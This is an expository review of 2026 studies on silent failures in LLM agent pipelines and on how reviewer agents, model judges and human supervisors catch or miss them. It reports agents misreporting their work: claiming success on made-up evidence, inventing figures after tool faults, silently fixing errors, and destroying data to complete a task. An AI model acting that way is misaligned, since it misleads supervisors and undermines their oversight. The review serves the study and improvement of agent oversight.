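In Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7. The point after which the agent did not recover came at about step 12, and the first outward sign of trouble, such as an error message, appeared at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

Most agents had fewer than the five steps to recover that these medians suggest. Within individual runs, the median gap between the decisive error and the loss of recovery was one step, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten. In one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed at step 2 without printing a message. The agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project. Recovery counted as lost by then only because the agent never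 managed it, and a person who saw the message might still have moved the files.

Visible signs of error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. By these figures, 65% of the runs with a visible sign failed, as did 68% of the runs without one. A supervisor who knew only that a run had hit an error would have learned almost nothing about whether it succeeded. This is the best evidence from agents for the view that an error notice with no further detail is not worth a supervisor's attention.

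The agent's response to the sign was more informative. Agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. This exaggerates the difference, because Zhao and colleagues counted only responses made before recovery was lost, which never happens in a successful run. Recovery length may be a fairer clue. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps and failed attempts took twelve, so a pipeline could alert its supervisor only to long recoveries.

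Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after the agent lost the chance to recover. In 26%, the agent faked success by claiming results or completion on made-up evidence. In 84% of these cases the faking began at or after that point, so it was usually a way of ending a failed run and seldom the original cause of the failure.

### When agents notice their own errors

An agent can report only the errors it notices. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line work and biological data analysis. People marked the first mistake in each run. After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs. This is close to the 27% calculated from Zhao and colleagues' data, but the two figures are not independent, because both teams took many of their runs from the same published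 collection.

The agents never noticed the first mistake in 38.5% of these runs. When they did notice, it was usually because the environment had printed an error message. Without such a message, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

Agents could fix a mistake without noticing it, and noticing one did not ensure that they fixed it. In software engineering, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests led them to correct code they had not recognised as wrong. In command-line work, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of tasks. If the two software engineering figures describe the same runs, agents solved the task without ever acknowledging the mistake in at least 48% of them.

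An agent asked to list its own mistakes would therefore omit many of them, even if it were honest. The omissions might be fewer than these figures suggest, because AI judges used the agent's written reasoning to decide whether it had noticed a mistake, and an agent could notice one without writing it down. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery and self-detection as "directional" because the samples were small.

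### Corrections that agents do not mention

Some agents make an error and still reach the right answer without mentioning the error. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning. They kept the problems on which the model continued without objecting, then told it to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong result before answering.

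Researchers tested two older models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, on 30 arithmetic problems, each with a false statement planted as if the model had made it. The models gave the right final answer on 77% and 70% of the problems, respectively, but named the error on only 17% and 0%. In the other correct cases, the model had worked out the answer again without naming the error. When the researchers presented the same false statement as if it came from an external memory store, the models named the error on 70% and 87% of the problems, and the share of right final answers did not change significantly. The models could evidently recognise the error, but they rarely pointed it out when it was presented as their own.

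These silent corrections leave less evidence than the corrections in the discount task, where the trace at least included the reviewer agent's objection. After a silent correction, even a complete trace contains a wrong value and later a right answer, with nothing to connect them, so a search for admitted mistakes would find none.

Silent correction may be less common in models trained to reason at length before answering. One such model, gpt-oss-20B, pointed out the planted error on 77% of the problems when told to audit its work, and DeepSeek-R1 pointed it out every time in a small test. The choice of problems also affects the results, because Chen and colleagues kept only those on which a model had already once failed to object.

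Silence about errors matters because models don't always correct them. In a separate test with a different prompt, Qwen adopted the planted error in its final answer about 83% of the time when the error was in its own reasoning, compared with at most 3.3% when it came from outside.

### Why success after a recovery step does not prove that it helped

A trace may show that an agent hit a problem, took a recovery step and then succeeded, but the agent might have succeeded without that step. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*. Their agent, based on the small model Qwen3-14B, did simulated household tasks through text commands. Partway through a task, the researchers showed it an outdated description of its surroundings. Four actions later, they split the run into two branches from the same state. In one branch the agent looked around again, and in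 the other it carried on.

| 65 tasks | Succeeded after looking again | Failed after looking again |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without looking again | 40 | 1 |
| Failed without looking again | 10 | 14 |

Someone who saw only the branches with the extra look would count 50 successes after a recovery step. The step rescued ten of those runs, while the other 40 also succeeded without it. It also caused one run to fail.

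Harm was more common in other conditions. In a larger set of 106 tasks, looking again rescued 17 runs and spoiled ten among those given an out-of-date description. Among runs given a correct description, it rescued two and spoiled six. An average success rate would show only the small net effect of these rescues and harms.

Even when a rescue is real, the logged explanation for it can be misleading. When Xiao and colleagues had the agent look again without giving it the new description, this still rescued eight of the same ten runs. A log entry of "checked again, found the error, finished the task" would therefore give the wrong reason for most of the rescues.

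The study used one small model and one kind of task, so its rates may not hold for other pipelines. The study's reasoning matters little for the database timeout in the discount task, because the agent could not continue without an answer. It matters more when a reviewer agent objects to correct work, because the revision might change nothing or introduce a new mistake.

Trying to undo earlier actions has similar risks. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that agents operating a desktop rarely returned to an earlier state unless told to. When the agents were given an explicit procedure for doing so, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, but EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. EvoCUA-32B was also worse at restoring earlier states. Each setting was run only twice, so either change could be due to chance. But the traces show how harm can occur.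 One agent believed it had returned to a font menu and scrolled to find a typeface, although the menu was no longer open.

### Invented answers after a tool fails

When an agent fails to recover from an error, it can report the failure or present a wrong answer as fact. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured both outcomes by deliberately introducing nine types of tool fault. Four agents did 30 tasks that involved reading files, querying databases and requesting data from a web server. Each task had another route to the answer. The table covers 2,100 runs with a fault. Its last column, calculated from the others, shows what share of the answers agents gave were wrong.

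| Agent | Right answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Reported failure or gave no answer | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 26% | 55% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33% | 19% | 48% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 19% | 18% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 68% | 6% | 27% | 8% |

Claude Haiku and DeepSeek recovered from errors almost equally often, but Haiku invented answers more than three times as often. An agent's recovery rate is therefore a poor guide to how far a supervisor can trust its answers.

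The type of fault affected how often agents invented answers even more than the choice of model did. When a tool refused permission, the agents reported failure in 78% of runs and invented an answer in 15%. When a tool returned only part of the data but appeared to work normally, they invented an answer in 38%. In one run, a file reader returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. In a comparison that changed only what the tool returned, partial data led to invented answers in 35% of runs, compared with 16% for a plain refusal.

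Agents that invented answers usually did so after few or no retries. When a fault persisted on retry, agents that had repeated a visibly failing call at least three times invented an answer in 7% of runs and reported failure in 82%, while those that had repeated it at most once invented an answer in 21%. Runs with at most one repeat were also far more common, so they contained over nine in ten of the invented answers.

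This complicates the earlier argument for using the retry count to decide which results to inspect. When agents gave an answer after three or more retries, it was wrong 39% of the time, compared with 31% after one retry or none. The difference is in the same direction as in the image-editing experiments, though the 39% figure is based on only about 23 runs. But a supervisor who inspected only the results with many retries would have missed nearly all the invented answers, because an agent that does not notice a fault has no reason to retry.

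### Telling the agent that a tool has failed

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how a model responds after a tool fails. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made sure the tool never returned a usable value. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either stated an unsupported value or gave a false reason for withholding it.

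The model's honesty depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported an error. The model never gave a dishonest answer when the tool returned an error status, but it did so 45% of the time when the tool returned the status "ok" with a redacted value. Not all of these were silent failures, because Sethi and colleagues also counted answers that presented unreadable text as the value, which a supervisor would probably notice.

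Adding a short instruction cut the rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. The instruction required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked, and it listed what counted as a failure, such as an empty result or a redacted value. Ninety-two cases improved and one got worse. The same instruction also helped with the standard prompts of three agent frameworks, though by less. However, every tool call in the test failed, so the results do not show how often the instruction would make a model report a failure when the data was good.

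An instruction never to invent values helped much less in Kaynar and colleagues' tests. It reduced invented answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall and did not help on partial data. Their instruction prohibited invention, while Sethi and colleagues' required a statement about the tool. The faults also differed. Sethi and colleagues' model could usually see that the value was missing or damaged, whereas half a sales table looks complete. An agent that mistakes partial data for complete data will report that the retrieval worked. Writing out its reasoning seems to give an agent some chance to notice the problem, because invented answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when agents acted without reasoning first.

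Both studies suggest that fault masking can harm the agent as well as the supervisor. When a tool returns whatever data it has instead of an error message, the pipeline may keep running, but the agent loses the sign that would have led it to retry or report a failure.

### Errors that were fixed and errors that only seemed to be

The argument for silent recovery covers errors that the pipeline has fixed, such as the database timeouts, but not errors that remain in the result. A supervisor who reads only the result may be unable to tell whether an error was fixed.

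Zhao and colleagues' data contain 610 successful runs and about 308 in which the agent faked success. If all of these runs had ended with the same report that the task was done, about a third of the reports would have been false. This figure excludes failed runs that the agent mistook for successes.

Checking the result does not always show whether an agent recovered properly from an error. *SecondChance* (2026) had agents continue tasks in which something had already gone wrong. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, 84 of the continued runs passed the benchmark's check, but 40 of those left the original error in place. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room, and completed its task. The benchmark counted the run as solved, and by the pipeline's own standard the agent had recovered from an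 error.

A rule that hides the errors a pipeline has handled, such as OpenTelemetry's, therefore depends on the pipeline identifying those errors correctly. In the sales example, the agent did not detect an error, so even a dashboard that displayed every detected error would have shown none. To expose the failure, someone would have had to compare the number of rows with the source or make the tool report that its output was incomplete.

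### Whether corrected errors predict later failures

None of these studies tests whether the errors an agent corrects predict its later failures, as corrected memory errors predicted uncorrectable ones in Google's servers. The closest evidence concerns errors within a single run. In Rahman and colleagues' data, steps were wrong 3–5% of the time after a correct step and 40–58% of the time after a wrong one. But these figures combine corrected and uncorrected errors, and an uncorrected error spoils the steps that build on it.

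A direct test would record the errors that a pipeline corrects during one period and check whether its failures in the next come from the same sources. Most benchmarks can't support such a test because they start every task in a fresh environment. For example, if an outdated tax note misled an agent in one task, the note would be gone in the next. The test requires running a pipeline in the same environment for weeks and regularly checking for silent failures.

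## Benchmark tests of reviewer agents

An agent that works alone misses many of its errors, so many pipelines add a reviewer agent. If the reviewer rejects an answer, the worker agent gets a written critique and can fix the error, as happened with the checkout page in the discount task. But the worker can also make a correct answer wrong, ignore the critique, or replace one wrong answer with another.

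### What happens after a rejection

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) counted these outcomes on 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers. The worker, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 52 of the problems unaided. Tanveer gave its 100 solutions to each of three reviewers: the worker's own model, a mid-sized model from another developer (gpt-oss-20b), and a small model that could solve almost none of the problems itself (Llama-3.1-8B). No reviewer saw the correct answers, and the worker could revise each rejected answer once.

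| | Worker's own model | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rejected | 59 | 28 | 2 |
| Wrong answer repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Right answer spoiled | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer replaced by another wrong one | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer left unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Right answer left unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Right answers at the end | 58 | 64 | 52 |

Review by gpt-oss-20b raised accuracy by 12 percentage points and did not turn any right answers into wrong ones. When the worker's own model was the reviewer, it caught more of the errors (41 of 48, compared with 27) but also rejected 18 of the 52 right answers, and accuracy rose by six points. That six-point gain and the difference in final accuracy between the two reviewers could both be due to chance.

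The worker limited the damage from self-review by ignoring 15 of the 18 mistaken critiques. In the other three cases, it changed its answer and the new answer was wrong. In one of them, the reviewer cited an irrelevant fact about circles in a triangle, and the worker changed a correct 17 to 7. If all 18 critiques had led to wrong answers, the worker would have ended with 43 right answers, fewer than without a review.

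Supervisors may be misled most when a worker replaces one wrong answer with another, because the trace shows an objection followed by a revision. With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, the worker changed 24 answers, and only half of the new ones were right. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) tested mostly older models and found that when an agent changed an answer after a debate or a self-review, the new answer was wrong 53–94% of the time. A pipeline that logged every revision as a corrected error would therefore overstate its coverage.

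How a pipeline delivers a critique also affects whether the worker uses it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs on 4,181 mathematics problems, using the same model for every role. In one, a planner, a worker and a reviewer each had a separate job. In the other, three agents discussed a shared answer that all had to approve. The specialised reviewer's warnings were right more often (86% compared with 64%), but a useful critique changed the next answer only 34% of the time, compared with 94% in the discussion. When Yang and colleagues made the worker acknowledge each critique, final accuracy fell, so an acknowledgement in a trace is poor evidence that the worker used the advice.

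The pipeline with the specialised reviewer still did much better than a single agent, solving 72.8% of problems on the first submission compared with 57.4%. However, it used about eight times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) over all attempts.

If the reviewer rewrites the work, the worker cannot ignore a bad critique. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on 116 programming problems. Reviewers could read the draft but not run it, and they had to return a complete program.

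| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Review helped the weaker writer, even when the reviewer was the same model, but review by the weaker model made the stronger writer's work worse. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working program with a new design that failed the hidden tests. The requirement to return a whole program may have encouraged such rewrites. Both models now have successors, so the ranking is out of date, but developers could easily repeat the mistake by pairing a strong worker with a cheaper reviewer.

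### When "reviewed" tells a supervisor nothing

Llama-3.1-8B rejected only two of the 100 answers in Tanveer's experiment, and the worker kept both. The review therefore changed no answers, although it doubled token use. Of the 98 answers that Llama accepted, 53% were right, compared with 52% of all 100. A supervisor who read that an answer had passed review would have learned almost nothing about whether it was right.

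Reading the review would not have helped much either. In one case, Llama restated the worker's reasoning in polished language, called it correct and endorsed an answer of 6, when the right answer was 133.

An acceptance may even mean no review took place. Tanveer's pipeline counted an empty or unreadable review as an acceptance. With a longer prompt, Llama mostly returned empty text, and a limit on the provider's service cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews. Tanveer flagged and reported these cases, but a summary that only called the answers "reviewed" would have hidden them.

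### Silent API failures

Even an able reviewer can't catch an error that leaves no sign in what it reads. Agents get much of their data through APIs, which let one program request data from another. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests with plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter, to 15 public research APIs. Eleven of the APIs answered at least one faulty request as if nothing were wrong, in one case with a count 691 times too large.

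Dip and colleagues then built a catalogue of 400 records with an API that had similar faults. They asked agents based on seven openly available models how many records met two or three conditions. They also devised a check that sends extra requests to the same API. In a shop's catalogue, for example, the counts of red shirts and non-red shirts must add up to the count of all shirts. If the API ignores the colour, the sum is too large.

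| Safeguard | Wrong counts in runs with a fault |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0% |
| Reviewer inspects each request before it runs | 73.8% |
| Model judge without the extra counts, as advice | 71.7% |
| Model judge without the extra counts, with blocking | 70.8% |
| Model judge with the extra counts, as advice | 71.2% |
| Model judge with the extra counts, with blocking | 6.1% |
| Warning when a count fails the check | 70.1% |
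| Warning, plus permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Software withholds counts that fail the check | 1.7% |

The reviewer used the same model as the agent and inspected requests before they ran. It never saw the wrong counts, so its failure is unsurprising. A judge that did see the counts was no more useful, because the wrong numbers looked no different from the right ones.

With the extra counts, the judge flagged 82.4% of the runs that had a fault. But in 77.4% of the flagged runs, the agent reported the suspect figure anyway. The agents had noticed the problem, since their stated confidence fell after a warning from the check, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. A supervisor who read those answers closely would have had a reason to doubt them, but the other 60% gave no such reason.

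Agents seem to have answered as if they had to give a number. They gave far fewer wrong answers when they received the warning and were also allowed to answer "cannot be determined", though the rate of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. A prompt that urged caution without giving evidence had almost no effect. Warnings work better on some newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong counts in 89.4% of runs without a safeguard and in 11.3% with the warning, but two other GPT-5.6 models still gave wrong counts in more than half of the runs after a warning.

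Software that withheld counts that failed the check worked for every model, but it also reduced the share of right answers in runs with a fault from 16.4% to 2.4%, because agents nearly always answered that they could not determine the count. Accuracy did not fall when the API worked properly. A supervisor can then see a failure that would otherwise have been silent, which is usually better. The check also misses some faults. On six new types of fault, some of which produced wrong counts that still added up, the software reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

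### False success and model judges

A builder might instead have a model judge read the whole trace after the agent finishes and decide whether the agent did the task. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested such judges on false successes, using 9,876 runs in which agents handled simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The benchmark identified the 1,730 failed runs by comparing each final database with the correct one.

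A program then sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. It counted a run as a false success if the message contained a phrase such as "has been processed" and no admission such as "I cannot". It labeled 616 runs as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as unclear. Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them.

Five judge models, each tested with five prompts, did little better than chance at telling false successes from real ones. Given one of each, the best judge would find the false success more suspicious 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. They rated failed runs as considerably more complete when the agent had claimed success than when it had admitted failure.

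Advani concluded that confident language misleads the judges, but that can't fully explain their errors, because hiding the last message from the best judge raised its score only from 58% to 64%. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

Simple statistical detectors, which Advani trained on labelled runs to recognise telltale words and phrases, did much better. On tasks they had not seen, they ranked the false success as more suspicious than the real one about 83% of the time. In 1,000 runs where the agent either succeeded or falsely claimed to, about 70 would be false successes. If a person could read only 100 of those runs, the ones flagged by the best detector would include about 50 of the false successes, or 72%, while those flagged by the best judge would include 13%. When the number of runs read was higher or lower, the detector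 found roughly four to eight times as many as the judge. The judge's figures come from a smaller sample in which almost half of the runs were false successes, but adjusting for this changes the comparison little.

Half of the detector's flags were still false alarms. Detectors trained on airline tasks also did much worse on shop tasks, and vice versa, until they had 50–100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting. Someone therefore has to check real outcomes before a detector can save work.

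False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telephone tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the service independently. The telephone result comes from one set of tasks with 15 false successes, and that set may differ from the others in other ways. But it fits the API results, in which judges became useful only once they had evidence that did not come from the agent.

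### Whether reviewers share the worker's blind spots

A reviewer built on the same model as the worker is likely to have the same gaps in knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that judge models overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because a judge approves wrong answers it would have given too.

Choosing a reviewer model from another developer may not help much. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Leading models from different developers shared errors about as much as models from one developer did. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never have happened if their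 errors were independent.

Two models whose errors overlap less may still miss almost as much together. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models judge true and false claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet both models accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another method of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as the overlap in errors.

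Other evidence is more favourable to mixed pairs. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found about 52%, and the difference between that and the mixed pair's result could be due to chance. So the mixed pair may have done better than the Claude pair because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Song also could not check the records of Claude's reviews against its original output.

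Reviewers built on the worker's model can also be too lenient when they review work in the conversation that produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated their own code more favourably in the conversation where they had written it than in a new one, and that the effect was strongest for code that was wrong. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code in the original conversation. Merely telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the bias. Builders can therefore avoid much of the bias by starting the reviewer in a new conversation, though this can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Self-review does not always make a model lenient, as the 18 right answers rejected in Tanveer's self-reviews show.

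Giving reviewers separate sources of information may matter more than using different models. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers who approved work by majority vote. When all three read the same faulty evidence, they approved wrong work 97.3% of the time if they were the same model and 96.8% if they were different models. When they used separate sources, the rate fell to 6.7%. The researchers programmed how the simulated reviewers would respond, so these numbers illustrate the argument rather than test it. In the discount task, even a more capable reviewer agent would probably have approved the checkout error if it had relied on the outdated note.

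### Rejections as a guide to what to inspect

The evidence a reviewer needs is often already in the trace. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They judged that an independent reviewer reading this evidence could have caught most of the errors, but they did not test one. They also used an AI model to label the runs, and because they sampled only failures, they left out cases in which agents used the evidence and succeeded. The API experiment did test such a reviewer, and a judge with the extra counts and the power to block a result reduced wrong answers to 6.1%.

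Able reviewers with good evidence therefore remove many errors, which is reason enough to use them. Their verdicts can also help a supervisor decide which results to inspect, as these figures calculated from Tanveer's counts show:

| Reviewer | Final answers right after acceptance | Final answers right after rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's own model | 34 of 41 (83%) | 24 of 59 (41%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51 of 72 (71%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
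| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 of 98 (53%) | 0 of 2 |

A supervisor who inspected every answer that the worker's own model had rejected would have found 35 of the 42 remaining wrong answers. With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, the same approach would have found 15 of 36. Self-review improved the answers less, but its rejections identified a larger share of the remaining errors. If the pipeline had delivered all 100 answers with the label "reviewed", the supervisor would not have known which ones had been rejected.

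The verdicts were so useful partly because the worker got almost half of the problems wrong. If it had got only 20% wrong, as in pipeline A, a reviewer with the same error rates would have rejected about 28 right answers for every 17 wrong ones. A supervisor would then need the critique as well as the verdict to dismiss the mistaken objections quickly. But if an objection cited an irrelevant theorem, dismissing it might take longer than checking the answer.

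## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

When a reviewer agent misses an error, the supervisor is the last person who could catch it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how often programmers catch such errors. In the study, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each supervised a coding agent on six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was right for one task and wrong for two. One of the wrong programs failed the automated checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The other passed the checks, and the researchers call its mistake a silent defect.

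Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the automated checks before moving on, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. In one task, the agent wrote a program to calculate what members owed after charges, refunds and cancellations. The program had a silent defect that made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. The checks did not cover this, but anyone who tried a charge with an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance.

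Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They also rated their confidence that the code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, they were almost as confident when the defect remained as when they had fixed it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly reports that people who overlooked a flaw in an AI's reasoning trusted it nearly as much as when the reasoning had no flaw. Supervisors have no reason to doubt a result if they haven't noticed its error, so they can't rely on their own confidence to tell them which results need a second look.

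Participants rarely missed defects because they had skipped checking altogether:

| How far participants got | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the automated checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. Many of their checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code, were too general to reveal anything. In five tasks, the output in front of participants showed the defect, but they did not realise what it meant.

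Most of the misses therefore happened because participants did not think of the right test. This may be a reason to show supervisors corrected errors, because a notice such as "the first version ignored refunds" would suggest a useful test for the next billing task. Nobody in the study saw such notices, so whether they would help is untested.

The 39% is specific to this study's tasks and participants. Participants fixed the refund defect in nine of 12 attempts, but only one in 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes. Beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. The study also put a silent defect in every third task. The experiments on rare targets suggest that people would miss a larger share of failures if they were as rare as in pipeline A. However, one participant said that the tasks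 felt low-stakes and that they would check more carefully if the work mattered.

### Alertness after a visible failure

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled an AI citing an article that did not exist and said this had "snapped me out of it". If visible failures have this effect, a pipeline that silently corrects its errors would remove a reminder to check.

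Overall, the experiment found no such effect. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the round's visible failure and 40% of those that came after it. But the result seemed to depend on whether a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after the visible failure, but one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time, and that a single success may undo this.

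The evidence for this is thin. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the two groups faced different mixtures of tasks, with only two tasks in common. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often people fixed each defect, but they estimated each of those rates from only 11 or 12 attempts. The counts also add up to 13 fixed defects, while the 40% implies 14. Recalculating one of the significance tests suggests that the missing defect belongs to the first group, which would make the contrast slightly larger.

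More seriously, fading alertness does not explain the lower figure. If a visible failure made people careful and the effect then wore off, they should have gone back to fixing about 39% of silent defects, as they did before the failure, but they fixed only 9%. Perhaps a success after a failure makes people less careful than they were at first, but chance or harder tasks could also have lowered the figure. The 39% is also an imperfect baseline, because by the second round everyone had already encountered a visible failure in the first.

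Even if the effect is real, a notice about a corrected error may not produce it. Participants had to deal with the visible failures before they could move on, whereas a notice requires no action. If notices worked just as well, supervisors would still miss most silent failures. Pipeline A corrects errors in 19 of every 100 tasks, so only about one silent failure in five would come directly after a corrected error. If supervisors caught 50% of those and 9% of the rest, they would catch about 17% of all silent failures, almost twice as many as without notices.

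Participants improved more clearly between the two rounds, fixing ten of 36 defects in the first and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them the results of their first three solutions. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Everyone received this feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Still, learning about failures they had missed may have helped participants more than encountering a visible failure did.

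### What people find in a full trace

If supervisors miss errors because pipelines hide the evidence, showing them everything should help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots of the pages it visits. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

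In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and worked around the problem by estimating it. Only three of these six participants noticed, although all six could have seen it in the trace. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

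The trace could also be wrong. In another task, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to a food order. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two items.

The second study tested three shorter displays. Participants spotted 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. The flowchart may also have done worst because it showed the agent's process. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable. A list of corrected errors might reassure people in the same way.

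For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the original trace for four and the new display for the other four.

| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
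| Wrong answers spotted | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to spot a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help people find more errors, judging by counts of wrong answers spotted, which were calculated from the published averages. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display because people mistakenly rejected two fewer right answers. People also seemed to find errors faster, but with so few participants this could be chance. The evidence that confidence rose among people who had missed an error is only slightly stronger.

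The added confidence may have come from the display's green ticks. The display showed a tick whenever the agent's trace described a requirement as met, even if it wasn't. Neither a better layout nor a list of corrected errors can reveal errors that the agent never detected.

### Taking part in the agent's work

Another approach involves the supervisor before the work is finished. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel that works in steps. It pauses when it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. The user can then see the formula, ask about it or correct it. Sixteen people did one task with Pista and another with a version that made all its changes at once and summarised them.

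Participants met 53% of the task requirements with Pista and 50% without it. They identified an average of 2.1 problems per session with Pista and 1.8 without, including problems that the software pointed out. The study was too small for either difference to be strong evidence that Pista helped. The spreadsheets contained whatever mistakes the agents happened to make, so the number of problems identified does not show what share of the mistakes participants caught.

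Pista had clearer effects on how well people understood the work and how they felt about it. Participants explained more fully what the agent had done and said they trusted it more. One "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Another kept checking by hand and still trusted the agent more.

Sabouri and colleagues interpret the extra trust as better calibrated, because participants could base it on work they had watched. That may be true of some participants, but the finished spreadsheets met on average only about half of the requirements with either version, so there was little improvement in the results to justify the extra trust.

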